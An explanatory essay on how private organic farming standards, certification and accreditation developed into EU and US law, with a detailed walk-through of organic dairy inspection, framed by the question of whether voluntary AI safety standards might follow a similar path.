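# From private organic standards to binding law: is there a template for AI safety standards?

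## What are private standards, certification and accreditation?

A private standard is a set of requirements written by a non-governmental body. Following it is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. Farmers' associations, retailers, engineering institutes and campaign groups all write private standards. Organic farming relied on them for decades. Growers' associations wrote their own definitions of organic farming and later sent inspectors to check whether members followed them. From the 1980s, governments wrote much of this into law, with licensed inspectors and penalties.

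A voluntary AI safety standard is a similar document in which a developer, a standards body or a group of firms sets out how to build, test and release AI systems so that they do not cause serious harm. Companies adopt it by choice, except where a law or a customer has begun to require it. Whether such standards could become binding law, as organic standards did, depends on who is harmed when a rule fails, what an inspector can measure and who could do the inspecting. It is easier to see how these things fit together in farming, where the arrangements are older and the product is familiar.

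### What the buyer of organic milk cannot see

A carton of organic milk in a European supermarket carries a green and white logo. Next to the logo, the European Commission requires a code number and the place of farming, for instance "EU Agriculture". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/848 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) sets the rules behind the logo. The cows must eat organic feed, apart from some listed exceptions, and must get outdoors, preferably onto pasture, whenever the weather, the season and the state of the ground allow. A cow from a conventional herd must live under the organic rules for six months before its milk counts as organic.

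The rules on medicine are stricter than those for ordinary milk. Farmers may not give cows antibiotics to prevent disease, but a vet may use them on a sick cow when other remedies are inappropriate. The farmer must then wait twice the usual legal period, and at least 48 hours, before selling the cow's milk as organic. A cow that receives more than three courses of antibiotics in twelve months loses its organic status and must go through conversion again.

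A shopper cannot check any of this by looking at the milk or drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for such products, extending an older classification of search and experience goods. Buyers can judge a search good, such as clothes, by inspecting it before they pay, and an experience good, such as wine, by consuming it, but they may never learn the quality of a credence good.

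*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two senses in which economists use the term "credence good". In the first, the customer does not know what they need. After a repair, for example, a car owner can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed all the new parts. In the second, which includes organic food, the customer knows what they want but cannot observe whether they got it.

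This problem is commercial as well as moral. Organic milk sells at a premium because it costs more to produce, and a dishonest seller can charge the premium for ordinary milk without bearing the extra cost. As the market grew, demand for organic food outran supply, and the resulting premiums gave sellers an incentive to cheat, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Overview of Existing Standards and Certification Programmes*. If buyers come to suspect cheating, they stop paying extra, and honest farmers lose their reason to farm organically.

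A brand's reputation gives buyers limited protection, because customers can punish only the cheating they discover. In a laboratory market with 936 participants, Dulleck and colleagues found that letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before did little to improve efficiency, while making sellers liable for insufficient quality improved it greatly. The market resembled car repair more than milk, so the result applies only loosely here. But milk drinkers have even less information for judging sellers than the participants, who at least learned whether a purchase had solved their problem.

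*The Quality of Audits* (Jahn, Schramm and Spiller, 2004) puts organic farming, geographical origin and animal welfare in a separate class of "Potemkin attributes", which no analysis of the finished product can detect. For milk, that is a little too strong. The review *Applications of Solution NMR Spectroscopy in Quality Assessment and Authentication* describes work by Erich and colleagues, who distinguished organic from conventional samples by combining measurements of their fats and isotopes. A meta-analysis of 170 studies, *Higher PUFA and n-3 PUFA, conjugated linoleic acid, α-tocopherol and iron*, found that the concentration of omega-3 fatty acids was about 56% higher in organic milk. This average across many farms gives some indication of what the cows ate, but it cannot show whether a particular farmer gave antibiotics to a healthy herd. Someone has to visit the farm and read the treatment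 records to find that out.

### Standard, certifier, accreditor

The answer that the organic trade arrived at, and shares with many other trades, has three layers.

The standard is the bottom layer and defines "organic" so that inspectors have criteria to check against. Five national associations founded the International Federation of Organic Agriculture Movements (IFOAM) in 1972 as the organic movement's umbrella body. In 1980 it published the first international organic standard, a general text from which governments and private bodies could develop more specific rules.

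The second layer is certification, in which an independent body inspects a producer or product and states in writing that it meets the standard. In the EU the certificate goes to a business, for a category of product and a set period, not to each carton. Every business that produces, processes or stores the milk before it reaches the shop generally needs its own certificate and must check those of its suppliers, so the reliability of the claim on the carton depends on several separate inspections. The code number on the carton identifies the body that inspects the last business to have produced or prepared the milk, usually the dairy.

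EU law calls such a certifier a control body if it is private and a state has delegated organic inspections to it. The control body must check each business at least once a year, with narrow exceptions for some small shops and direct sellers.

Certification alone is not enough because the certifier is usually a business too, and its income comes from the firms it inspects. Jahn and colleagues describe its incentives with a model borrowed from financial auditing. A thorough inspection costs more, and a strict certifier may lose the client to a more lenient one. But if a slack inspection comes to light, the certifier faces damage to its reputation and possible claims for compensation. The model predicts that certifiers will inspect less thoroughly where discovery is unlikely.

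Accreditation, the third layer, is a formal check that a certification body is competent and impartial. The European Union requires it for organic control bodies. Elsewhere it is often optional. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, advises companies to look for an accredited certifier but adds that an unaccredited one is not necessarily disreputable. ISO itself writes standards and certifies no one, so a company that calls itself "ISO certified" holds a certificate from another organisation. The international authority for accreditation bodies is the Global Accreditation Cooperation, which recently replaced two older organisations.

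It is unclear how much accreditation, the third layer, adds. Jahn and colleagues describe it as a largely formal act that does not include observing inspectors at work. Some schemes therefore add another control. EU organic law, for example, requires public authorities to audit the control bodies at least once a year. The layers also cost money. *Voluntary standards, certification, and accreditation in the global organic agriculture field* (Fouilleux and Loconto, 2017) points out that each layer is itself a market for services, built on top of the market for organic food.

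### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, gives "independent" a technical meaning. A first-party check is done by the provider of the product, as when a dairy farmer goes through the rules and signs a declaration. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, as when a supermarket sends its own staff to the farm. A third-party check is done by a person or organisation that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product, and only a third party's statement counts as certification.

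The terms "first party" and "second party" are easy to misapply. An outside consultant who audits a company on its behalf and under its control is still performing a first-party check. Regulators who act to protect consumers are listed as examples of second parties because they represent users' interests.

The group that writes a standard need not be the one that checks compliance. FAO applies the same labels to who writes a standard: producers wrote the first organic standards, while a group of buyers wrote EurepGap, a standard for farm produce. Producers can also write a standard and have an outsider verify compliance, which is roughly how organic farming developed. Organic associations at first certified their own members, but over time their certification units became more independent, to avoid conflicts of interest and reassure a growing public.

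### Process standards and outcome standards

The EU regulation defines organic production as the use of production methods that comply with its rules. This makes it a process standard. It sets rules for how milk is produced, for example, but no required result for the milk itself. An outcome standard sets a measurable result, such as a maximum level of a pesticide in food or a maximum failure rate for a brake.

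A standard can set a numerical limit and still regulate practices rather than outcomes. The regulation limits livestock to the equivalent of 170 kg of nitrogen from manure per hectare per year. This cap restricts how many animals a farmer may keep on the land, but it does not measure how much nitrate ends up in the groundwater, which also depends on soil, rain and timing.

ISO 14001 is a widely used process standard for environmental management. According to FAO, it requires a company to have an environmental policy, assigned responsibilities, staff training, documentation and monitoring, but sets no performance targets beyond compliance with local law. Two factories could therefore pollute in very different amounts and both qualify for certification.

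Process standards are practical because an inspector can check them with a visit and a look at the files, even where nobody has a reliable test of the result. But they depend on the belief that the prescribed method leads to the result people want, and sometimes it does not. Jahn and colleagues recall the nitrofen scandal, in which someone stored organic grain in a warehouse contaminated with a pesticide. The certifier did not discover the contamination, though a residue test, which belongs to an outcome standard, could have.

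### Six ways to legal force

Standards are voluntary by default. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (Winfield and Studley, 2023) cites the British standard for standards, which lists two exceptions. A regulation may require people to apply a standard, or other parties may make it a commercial necessity, for example in a contract. A supermarket that stocks only certified milk can leave a dairy with little choice but to get certified. That pressure comes from the market, but the state can also give force to a private standard, in at least six ways.

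1. Legislators copy its content into a statute. The EU's first organic regulation, of 1991, drew on the guidelines of organic farming organisations.
2. A statute refers to it. The current EU organic regulation requires control bodies to meet an international standard for certifiers, which it names without reproducing the text.
3. Following it creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that whoever follows the standard is taken to meet the law's matching requirements unless shown otherwise. Becker, Junginger and colleagues (2021), in *AI at work*, found 529 entries on the list of standards with this effect under the EU's Machinery Directive.
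4. It earns a safe harbour from liability. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives companies a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework.
5. Courts use it to judge reasonable care. German product law contains phrases such as "state of the art", and Becker and colleagues note that compliance with standards counts in a manufacturer's favour when liability is in question.
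6. Public buyers demand it. British government departments must buy legal and sustainable timber, and they accept certificates from the Forest Stewardship Council, a private scheme, as evidence.

Once legislators have copied a private standard into law, only they can amend the legal text, and the private body can revise its own version without changing anyone's legal duties. The private body keeps more power when the law refers to its standard instead. The EU organic regulation refers to the most recent version of the certifiers' standard, so a revision can change what the law requires, but only after the EU has published a reference to it in its Official Journal.

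They also differ in strength. The standards behind a presumption of conformity remain legally optional. A machine builder may prove safety some other way, but this is often so expensive that few would try. Safe harbours and judgments of reasonable care matter when a company is sued or fears it will be. Procurement rules affect only firms that want to sell to the state.

Organic law took the first way for its farming rules. Arcuri (2015), in *The Transformation of organic regulation*, calls the change of a private standard into a public one "publicization", and describes organic farming as the only regime of its kind to have gone from purely private rules to a public monopoly on the minimum standard. Private organic labels still exist in the EU and may appear on the carton beside the official logo, but only if the milk also meets the regulation. The monopoly covers only the organic claim,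 so a dairy farmer who never makes that claim can ignore the organic rules.

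## How did private organic standards become European and national law?

Organic farmers had been writing rules for one another for about sixty years when the European Community adopted its own in 1991. The Community took most of its rules on growing crops from those earlier texts, either directly or through national laws that had borrowed from them. It wrote most of the rules on labels, inspection and imports itself.

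### Rules for members

Demeter is one of the oldest organic labels still in use. German followers of the philosopher Rudolf Steiner, who called their method biodynamic farming, began to sell produce under the Demeter name in 1928 and set conditions for its use. In Britain, the Soil Association published its first organic standard in 1967. These rules bound only the farmers who had joined. Standards were also used for teaching. Fomsgaard (2006), in *The Evolution and Status of Organic Principles in an International Perspective*, reports that the Soil Association and several French organisations worked on standards in the early 1970s to guide newcomers.

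The five organisations that founded IFOAM at Versailles in 1972 each had their own idea of organic farming. They were the Soil Associations of Britain and South Africa, Sweden's Biodynamic Association, the American publisher Rodale Press and the French association Nature et Progrès. Members agreed on their first common statement, a list of eleven principles, at a conference in Sissach, Switzerland, in 1977. A farmer could act on some of the principles directly, such as keeping the soil fertile over the long term. Others were closer to a social programme: decentralised processing and marketing, a living for farmers that let them develop as human beings, and a system that was "aesthetically pleasing" to people inside and outside it.

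A committee led by European associations then began to turn the principles into a standard. Not every member saw the need. Fomsgaard notes that Japan's main organic association long avoided writing standards, partly because the climate varies so much across the country and partly because its farmers dealt with consumers face to face. A written standard matters more when food is sold to distant buyers who can't ask the farmer how it was grown.

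Gould (2013) describes the resulting Basic Standards of 1980 as a "standard for standards" that wasn't detailed enough to enforce fully. The 1982 edition, IFOAM's *Standards of Biological Agriculture for International Trade and National Standards*, fills only a few pages and was valid for two years. It left national associations to decide how long farmers had to wait after giving an animal antibiotics before selling its produce as organic, how much pesticide residue to accept in bought-in feed, and what counted as industrial livestock farming, which the standard banned without defining. Farmers earned the right to use the label by promising in writing to follow a member association's standards.

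### The first national laws

*Standards and Regulations*, by Huber, Kilcher and Schmid, names Austria and France among the countries that took the first legislative steps, in the 1980s. France's farm act of 1980 recognised farming without synthetic chemicals, and the state later approved private associations' rulebooks. Austria added a definition of organic food to its national food code in 1983. Denmark passed an organic farming act in 1987 and made the state responsible for inspections. Britain took a softer approach with a government-backed register called UKROFS, which announced its own standards in May 1989.

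Governments had regulated organic farming in four different ways. In France, private standards remained in use with state approval, while in Denmark public officials carried out the inspections. A grower who wanted to export organic carrots could face one definition of "organic" at home, another across the border, and in many countries no legal definition at all.

### Why the Commission acted

The European Commission, which drafts Community law, became interested in organic farming in the mid-1980s. According to IFOAM EU Group's *The New EU Regulation for Organic Food and Farming* (2009), organic farming was growing fast, shoppers were paying premium prices and sellers were claiming many benefits. The Commission wanted to know what controls would protect consumers and what recognition the claimed benefits might deserve.

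The preamble to the Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 2092/91* (1991) gives the reasons that the member states eventually agreed on. The ministers noted that food was being sold with labels stating or implying that it was produced organically or without synthetic chemicals. Demand was rising, but only some member states had rules. They reasoned that common rules would ensure fair competition among producers and make organic products more credible to consumers.

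Trade between member states mattered as much as honest labelling. The Commission first planned a directive, which sets aims and leaves each country to write its own provisions. After several years of drafting, it proposed a regulation instead, which applies directly and in the same words in every member state. Under Article 12 of the final text, member states could not keep out each other's organic produce because of how it was grown or labelled, as long as it met the common rules.

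The Community also had too much food. By the late 1980s, farm policy had achieved its original goal of near self-sufficiency and was moving towards quality and the environment, according to *The European regulatory system* (2001), an article in the trade journal The Organic Standard. Under a 1989 scheme that paid farmers to produce less, the Community officially recognised organic farming for the first time as a way to avoid surpluses. The ministers repeated the argument in the preamble of 1991, saying that organic farmers used land less intensively, so more of them might help to bring supply back into line with demand. Gibbon (2006), in *Decoding Organic Standard-Setting and Regulation in Europe (1991-2005)*, adds a political reason from earlier studies by Michelsen and Barling. The officials who wanted to reform farm policy had little support from the mainstream farmers' organisations,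 and this left room for organic farming.

The law was meant to ensure that claims about farming methods were true, and food safety was hardly among the reasons for it. The preamble mentions pesticide residues and harm to the environment, but Article 10 prohibited labels from suggesting that the official inspection mark guaranteed better taste, nutrition or health.

### Why the Commission turned to IFOAM

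Accounts differ on who started the process. The IFOAM EU Group, writing in 2009, credits authorities who noticed a growing market. Gibbon interviewed leading figures in the organic sector in 2004 and 2005, and they agreed that the initiative had come from the movement, first in the member states and then at European level. They said the movement was prone to splits, so a public body had a better chance of establishing one basic standard. They also said the state could act more effectively against fraud and against free riders, who used the word "organic" without bearing the costs. They were less clear about which organisations had pressed hardest. Both accounts come from people in the movement looking back over fifteen years or more. They are compatible, because some organic farmers were asking for a law when the Commission had its own reasons to write one.

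Once the Commission had decided to act, it needed people who knew what organic farmers did. Even in 2005, its organic farming unit had only three expert staff, by Gibbon's count. IFOAM was the obvious source of expertise, and in 1987 IFOAM formed an "EC Delegation" to advise and negotiate.

IFOAM had too little money and staff to run a large lobbying campaign. In *A Look at the Development of IFOAM in Its First 25 Years*, Geier recalls a budget of 6,000 dollars in 1976 and a crisis in 1981, when the federation had about 11,000 dollars and needed 50,000 to pay for a full-time secretariat. Geier became its first full-time manager in February 1987, the year of the delegation, and took over twelve boxes of papers and an old mechanical typewriter. But IFOAM could offer a text that associations in dozens of countries had already accepted, and people who could explain it.

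The delegation had no vote, because only the Commission could propose a law and only the Council, made up of national ministers, could adopt one. IFOAM could offer expertise while the drafts were still open, as national officials were doing. A junior British minister told Parliament that officials had attended five meetings in Brussels since 1987 on successive Commission drafts (Hansard, 1989). Britain also sent the Commission a copy of the new UKROFS standards. After the Commission published its formal proposal in December 1989, another British minister called it impractical and too weak to protect consumers, and said the ministry was trying to make it compatible with Britain's more developed standards (Hansard, 1990).

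During the same years, IFOAM's technical committee worked on a major revision of its Basic Standards, which the members approved in 1989 at their assembly in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. In June 1990, at a conference in Budapest, the members set up an EU working group so that associations from the member states could agree on common positions.

Many in the movement were uneasy about this. The IFOAM EU Group writes that recognition might bring money, "but control meant losing control". Gibbon, citing a 1994 study by Tate, reports that after the regulation appeared, organic farmers in northern Europe thought its rules undemanding. They also feared that southern producers would face less strict checks, because each member state would supervise its own certifiers.

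The Council adopted the regulation on 24 June 1991, and it entered into force on 22 July, the day of its publication. The labelling rules were to apply a year later. According to the IFOAM EU Group, the law began to bind the organic trade on 1 January 1993.

### What the regulation took over

The law is closely related to the 1982 standard. Some of the differences may have come from IFOAM itself rather than from officials, because the drafters could also draw on IFOAM's 1989 revision.

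The IFOAM text and the regulation match most closely in their rules on soil and pests. The IFOAM text calls for rotations with legumes, green manures and deep-rooting plants, and the regulation prescribes the same three. IFOAM wanted farmers to protect the natural enemies of pests by providing "hedges, nesting sites, etc."; the regulation lists "hedges, nesting sites, release of predators". Both allow farmers to burn off weeds with a flame and to start compost with biodynamic preparations. These preparations come from Steiner's followers, and civil servants are unlikely to have thought of them independently.

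IFOAM generally required two years to convert from conventional farming. The Council's regulation requires the same for annual crops, counted up to sowing, and three years for fruit trees and other perennials. IFOAM also expected farmers to convert the entire holding eventually, with exceptions only in cases of particular difficulty. The regulation instead lets a farmer run an organic unit and a conventional one side by side, provided that the land and stores are clearly separate and the two units do not grow the same variety. This makes conversion less risky for the farmer, but it also means that chemicals forbidden on organic fields can be kept nearby. Some private associations kept the stricter rule: *Analysis of EEC Regulation 2092/91* (Schmid, Huber and colleagues, 2007) found nine European standards that still required the whole farm to convert, only one of them governmental.

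Both texts also list the fertilisers and pesticides that organic farmers may use. The lists overlap heavily, with sulphur, copper compounds, soft soap and plant extracts such as pyrethrum on both, but neither is consistently stricter than the other.

| Substance | IFOAM, 1982 | Council of the European Communities, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine against pests | Only in absolute necessity, if the national association agrees | Not on the list |
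| Chilean nitrate or urea | During conversion, with yearly approval | Not on the list |
| Sewage sludge | National associations decide, with caution | Not on the list |
| Guano | Allowed | Not on the list |
| Basic slag, a by-product of steelmaking | In certain cases, pending a decision | Allowed |
| Compost from household refuse | National associations decide, with caution | Allowed |

Farmers could use only substances on the regulation's lists, although member states could authorise others during the first year. On several of these points the law was stricter than the older private text, which weakens the complaint that the Council had lowered the standard. The greater change was in who decided doubtful cases. IFOAM had left them to its national associations, while the regulation settled most of them in an annex that only the Community could amend.

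The regulation does not list the aims of organic farming, and nothing in its production rules deals with energy or farm incomes. IFOAM's 1982 standard did list aims, including minimal use of fossil energy and a decent return for farmers. They were the first seven of the eleven principles of 1977, with some rewording. Fomsgaard quotes Lawrence Woodward, a former chairman of IFOAM's board, who argued bitterly that governments had adopted only the achievable parts of organic practice, such as certifying raw materials, and had left out harder questions such as energy and the scale of production. Woodward has a point, but IFOAM had itself dropped decentralised marketing and the aesthetically pleasing system from its aims by 1982, years before the Commission's first draft.

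The 1982 IFOAM standard was weakest on enforcement. It "strongly recommended" that associations test their members' soil and produce, but gave no rules for inspectors. The regulation added a full system of inspection and penalties, and rules on labels and imports, which the standard did not cover.

### Does the regulation derive from IFOAM's standards?

People who write about organic law often say that it derives from private standards. IFOAM has described its own standards as a model for numerous major laws, and Gibbon's sources in the movement and the EU institutions broadly agreed that the original EU regulation was based on IFOAM's Basic Standards. However, *Revising EU regulations for organic agriculture*, a page from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, attributes the regulation to governmental standards in several member states. The Organic Standard credits both private standards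 and government rules.

The law never mentions IFOAM, so its text does not settle the matter. The preamble refers to rules that some member states had already adopted and to existing codes of practice. The closest thing to an acknowledgement is a transitional clause that let farmers who had already been working organically count those years towards conversion if they had followed national rules or, failing that, "the recognized international standards for organic production". In 1991 that phrase almost certainly meant IFOAM's standards in most cases, since the United Nations' food standards body was only beginning its own work on the subject.

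These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Gibbon's sources also said that the earlier national rules were based largely on the Basic Standards, so a drafter who copied from a member state was often copying from IFOAM indirectly. This and the shared wording make "derives" a fair description of the rules for growing crops. The word is wrong for the rest of the regulation and leaves out the national governments' contribution.

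### From crops to livestock

The first version of the law covered little beyond plants. The ministers asked the Commission to propose rules for animals by July 1992. That date passed, and the preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1804/1999* (1999) gives a later one, 30 June 1995. The 1999 regulation added livestock to the law eight years after the original regulation. Until then, member states could apply their own rules for livestock, as Britain did from 1993.

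Much of the delay came from disagreement over what organic livestock farming was. Gibbon observes that European ways of keeping animals vary with climate and culture, and that north and south differ more over livestock than over crops. Commission officials gave this diversity as their reason for writing much more prescriptive rules for livestock than for crops. In 1982, IFOAM had called it "desirable" not to exceed the equivalent of three large animals per hectare, and had let national associations allow up to 20% non-organic feed. The 1999 amendment set maximum animal numbers per hectare and minimum floor space for each kind of animal, and it aimed at entirely organic feed. The Council eased the rules with exemptions, and the requirement for fully organic feed did not take effect until August 2005. The amendment also banned genetically modified organisms, which hardly anyone was thinking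 about when IFOAM wrote its first standard.

Smaller changes were frequent, and Gibbon counted thirty amendments up to October 2005. The Council had let the Commission amend the technical annexes, with a committee of national representatives voting on each draft. In 2001, according to The Organic Standard, 62 of the committee's 87 weighted votes were enough to approve a draft. IFOAM had no seat on the committee, but its European group met the Commission regularly and could lobby national governments.

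### The rewrite of 2007

In 2004 the Commission published an action plan for organic farming with 21 measures, eight of them about changes to the regulation. The plan did not include replacing the regulation, so the organic sector was surprised when the Commission proposed a replacement in December 2005, after giving member states and interested groups three weeks to comment on an outline. By then about 149,000 farms were organic or in conversion (European Parliament, 2005), and many people had a stake in the new wording.

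One part of the draft would have restricted private organic standards, probably in response to complaints about trade, some of which reached Gibbon. A few private certifiers were so dominant in their home countries that their stricter standards worked like public law. Until 2004, Sweden's KRAV accepted products as equivalent only if an IFOAM-accredited certifier had approved them. Traders made similar complaints about the Soil Association in Britain and Skal in the Netherlands. A product could meet all the European rules and still have trouble getting into shops, which a common regulation was supposed to prevent. But the private associations saw a stricter standard as the reason to have their own label.

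The negotiations lasted eighteen months. Most member states and the organic sector opposed the draft. The Parliament, which then had only an advisory role in farm policy, withheld its opinion to try to win more power, and the Council could not legally decide without it. Austria and then Finland produced three compromise papers while chairing the Council. In November 2006 an initiative by France and Germany led to the version that broke the deadlock. It deleted the articles restricting private standards and made the EU's organic logo compulsory. *EU Regulation 2092/91*, an overview of the older law, records that the logo had been voluntary since its introduction in 2000.

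The outcome was a partial success for the movement. It kept its stricter private labels, but according to Huber and colleagues it still objected to the compulsory logo, the provisions on genetically modified organisms and the lack of any formal role for interested groups. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation 834/2007* (2007) also restored an explicit definition of the objectives and principles of organic production, which the 1991 law had left out. Ministers hoped this would lead countries to interpret the rules in the same way and would increase consumer confidence.

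Private and public rules had diverged by then. Schmid and colleagues built a database for the Commission to use during the revision, comparing the old regulation with 34 national and private standards from 17 countries and with three international standards. They recorded 714 differences, many of them concerning fertilisers, feed and animal housing. Some standards covered matters for which the EU had no organic rules, such as energy use and biodiversity. Otto Schmid, the lead author, had coordinated IFOAM's technical committee when it prepared the 1982 standard.

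The new regulation applied from January 2009. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), the European Commission sought to replace it too, citing a world market that had quadrupled since 1999. The resulting law, Regulation 2018/848, has applied since the start of 2022. This time the Parliament was a full co-legislator, as it had wanted to be in 2006. The most important change for producers outside Europe was to limit equivalence, the acceptance of different rules that achieve the same aims. Certifiers abroad could previously apply their own standards if the EU judged them equivalent. Under the 2018 regulation they must apply the EU's rules, unless their country has a trade agreement that provides otherwise.

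### How the rules spread abroad

The law affected foreign farmers from the beginning. Under the 1991 regulation, imported organic food had to come from a system with equivalent rules and equally effective inspection. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, New Zealand and Switzerland won recognition for their whole systems, which according to Gibbon took up to four years. Other countries wrote national laws, hoping to reach European, American or Japanese buyers more easily. By 2005, 29 countries outside the EU had organic regulations.

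To help governments write such laws, the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the food standards body of two UN agencies, approved guidelines for organic crops in 1999 and for livestock in 2001. IFOAM helped draft the guidelines, but Gibbon found only a few national laws that they had directly influenced.

### The American route

In the United States, individual states passed organic laws before Congress did. Oregon passed one in 1973 and California in 1979, and by 1990 about twenty states had their own laws, with differing definitions. Private certifiers worked alongside the states. Organic farmers and traders asked Congress for a single definition, and it passed the Organic Foods Production Act as part of the 1990 farm bill. The act's stated purposes were close to the European ones. It was meant to set national standards for marketing food as organic, assure consumers that those standards were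 consistent, and make trade between states easier.

Congress gave the private sector a more formal role than the Europeans did. The Act created a National Organic Standards Board of fifteen people, including farmers, food processors, environmentalists, consumer advocates, a retailer, a scientist and a certifier. The Secretary of Agriculture appoints the members and usually need only consider their advice, but may not allow organic farmers to use a synthetic substance unless the board has proposed it. IFOAM never had a comparable power in Brussels.

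The board spent several years on its recommendations, and in December 1997 the Department of Agriculture published a draft rule that departed from them. According to Gibbon, the changes would have permitted genetically modified organisms, irradiation and sewage sludge in organic production. The department received more than 275,000 public comments, overwhelmingly hostile, and dropped all three changes. It published a new draft in March 2000 and the final rule that December. The national programme took effect in October 2002, twelve years after the Act.

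Some scholars, mainly American, whose work Gibbon reviews, treat the 1997 draft as evidence that regulation tends to reduce organic farming to a list of permitted techniques and to serve large food companies. Others, mostly outside the United States, reply that agribusiness applied pressure but usually lost. The fate of the draft supports the second view, though such victories were not always secure. In 2003 a Georgia congressman, acting for a single poultry company, added an amendment to a spending bill to waive the organic feed requirement whenever organic feed cost more than twice as much as ordinary feed. Congress repealed the waiver within months.

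### What had to be in place first

By the late 1980s the associations had a definition of organic crop growing that farmers in many countries already followed, so neither the Commission nor the US Congress had to start from scratch. The difference between the crop and livestock rules suggests that this agreement sped up legislation. The crop rules, on which the associations largely agreed, took about four years to go from first drafts to law, while the livestock rules took eight years more because practice varied widely. Gibbon's interviewees said that IFOAM's members agreed less and less as the EU moved further beyond the federation's Basic Standards, and that IFOAM lost influence as a result.

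The 1991 regulation gave member states nine months to set up an inspection system. Private certifiers already worked in several countries, and governments could meet the deadline more easily by approving and supervising them. These certifiers were useful but not essential, since Denmark and Finland had their ordinary food inspectors check organic farms instead. But every government needed inspectors who knew how to check a farm against written rules.

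The law also had supporters among the people it would bind, which is unusual. Honest organic farmers lost sales to competitors who made false claims, so a legal definition with penalties protected their income as well as their customers. Farmers who made no organic claims had little reason to object. Most of the opposition came from within the organic movement and was about who would write the rules and how strict they would be.

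The American case is a reason not to overstate these advantages. In 1990 the United States also had working certifiers, rough agreement on what organic meant and producers who wanted a federal law, but it took twelve years to put one into effect. Part of that time was spent on a draft in which the department set aside the definition that organic farmers and their customers already shared.

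## How is an organic producer inspected, certified and punished?

A farmer who wants to sell organic milk in the EU has to join the control system about two years before selling any. Suppose the farmer keeps sixty cows on grassland, grows some barley to feed them and has always farmed conventionally. The main rules are in the 2018 organic regulation, whose amended text is on EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's legal database. Several more detailed laws set how often inspectors must visit and what they must check.

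### Joining the system

The farmer first notifies the national authority and, in countries with several control bodies, says which one they have chosen to inspect the farm. Farmers can't hold certificates from two control bodies in one country for the same category of product, so a single body oversees all the milk the farm sells. Anyone who follows the rules and pays a reasonable fee has a right to be included in the control system.

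The farmer also signs a declaration that describes the farm and the precautions against contamination. In it, the farmer promises to warn buyers in writing if a suspected breach cannot be ruled out, and agrees that the farm's inspection file will be passed to any new control body. A farmer can still leave a strict certifier for a lenient one, the danger in Jahn and colleagues' model, but under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/279* (2021), the new body has to request the file and make sure that the farmer deals with any breaches recorded in it.

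### Two years of conversion

The conversion period cannot start before the notification. The authority may count earlier years only if the land was in certain environmental schemes that kept unauthorised substances off it, or if the farmer can prove that nobody had used such substances there for at least three years.

The two-year rule of 1991 still applies to the barley fields, and grassland also needs two years under organic rules before the grass counts as organic feed. If the farmer converts the land and the existing herd together, the milk becomes organic when the land does. Cows that join the herd later need the six-month conversion described earlier.

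During these two years the farmer bears most of the costs of organic farming without receiving the organic price. Crops can carry an "in-conversion" label after twelve months, but milk cannot.

The whole farm normally has to convert to organic production. A farmer may keep a separate conventional unit, but only with different species of livestock, so an organic dairy farmer could keep conventional pigs but not a second, conventional dairy herd. The inspector then also checks the pig unit's records and stores, because feed or medicine could move between the units.

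### The yearly inspection

The yearly check normally includes a visit. The control body may skip the visit if the farm seems low-risk and has gone three years without a breach that affected its products' organic status. Even then, visits may be no more than 24 months apart. The European Commission also sets minimums that each control body must meet across all its clients.

| Type of check | Legal minimum per year |
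|---|---|
| Verification of compliance | Every certified business |
| Controls on top of the yearly verification | 10% |
| Controls without notice | 10% of all controls |
| Sampling for laboratory tests | 5% of businesses |

A control body with 1,000 clients would therefore carry out about 1,100 controls a year, at least 110 of them unannounced, and take samples from at least 50 clients. It can apparently count the same visits toward both 10% quotas by making the additional controls unannounced. At these rates, an average farm would be sampled once in twenty years. But control bodies must choose by risk, so a grass farm with a good record may wait longer, and a grain trader who handles both organic and conventional wheat can expect tests much more often.

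On the dairy farm, the inspector walks the fields and looks at the barns, feed store and medicine cupboard, but much of the work is reading records. For each treated cow, the farmer must have recorded the diagnosis, the drug, the dose, the dates and the waiting time before selling the milk. The farmer must also have records of what the cows ate, when they grazed, where bought animals came from and what went onto each field. If the farmer used an exemption, for instance to buy conventional heifers because no organic ones were available, the inspector will want to see the permission.

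The inspector then checks the accounts in the two ways that *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/771* (2021) requires. A traceability check follows individual deliveries through invoices, lot numbers and suppliers' certificates to confirm that goods sold as organic were organic when they arrived. A mass balance check compares quantities to see whether the farm could have produced as much organic food as it sold.

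For the mass balance, suppose the sixty cows each give about 6,500 litres of milk a year, or 390,000 in total. If the farm has sold 430,000 litres as organic, the farmer has to explain the other 40,000. The inspector can do a similar calculation for feed. If the farm's own fields and its purchases of organic feed could have fed only 45 cows, the rest of the feed came from somewhere else. The calculation has to include stocks, losses and last year's yields. It also has to include any organic milk sold as conventional, because the farmer could otherwise sell the same amount of conventional milk as organic.

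An announced visit gives a dishonest farmer time to hide banned drugs, but not to change the invoices at the dairy that bought the milk. When different control bodies inspect the farm and the dairy, they must exchange the information needed for these checks. A mass balance works well against people who relabel conventional goods as organic, but much less well against breaches that barely change the quantities, such as giving one cow a banned drug. Inspectors also examine only the products and months they select according to risk, rather than the whole year.

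### The certificate and the logo

If the farm passes the inspection, the control body issues a certificate, electronically wherever possible. The farm may not sell anything as organic without it. The authorities publish a list of certified businesses, so the dairy can look up the farm before collecting its milk.

The labelling rules matter more to the dairy that fills the cartons than to the farmer, who sells the milk in bulk and may never print a label. The dairy can call its strawberry yoghurt organic and use the logo only if at least 95% of the farm ingredients by weight are organic. Below that level, it can mention the organic ingredients only in the ingredients list.

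### When a laboratory finds a residue

If a test finds weedkiller in the farm's barley, the residue shows that the barley came into contact with the chemical, but not how. The farmer may have sprayed the field, the wind may have carried spray from a neighbour's land, or a contractor may have used a trailer that had just held conventional grain.

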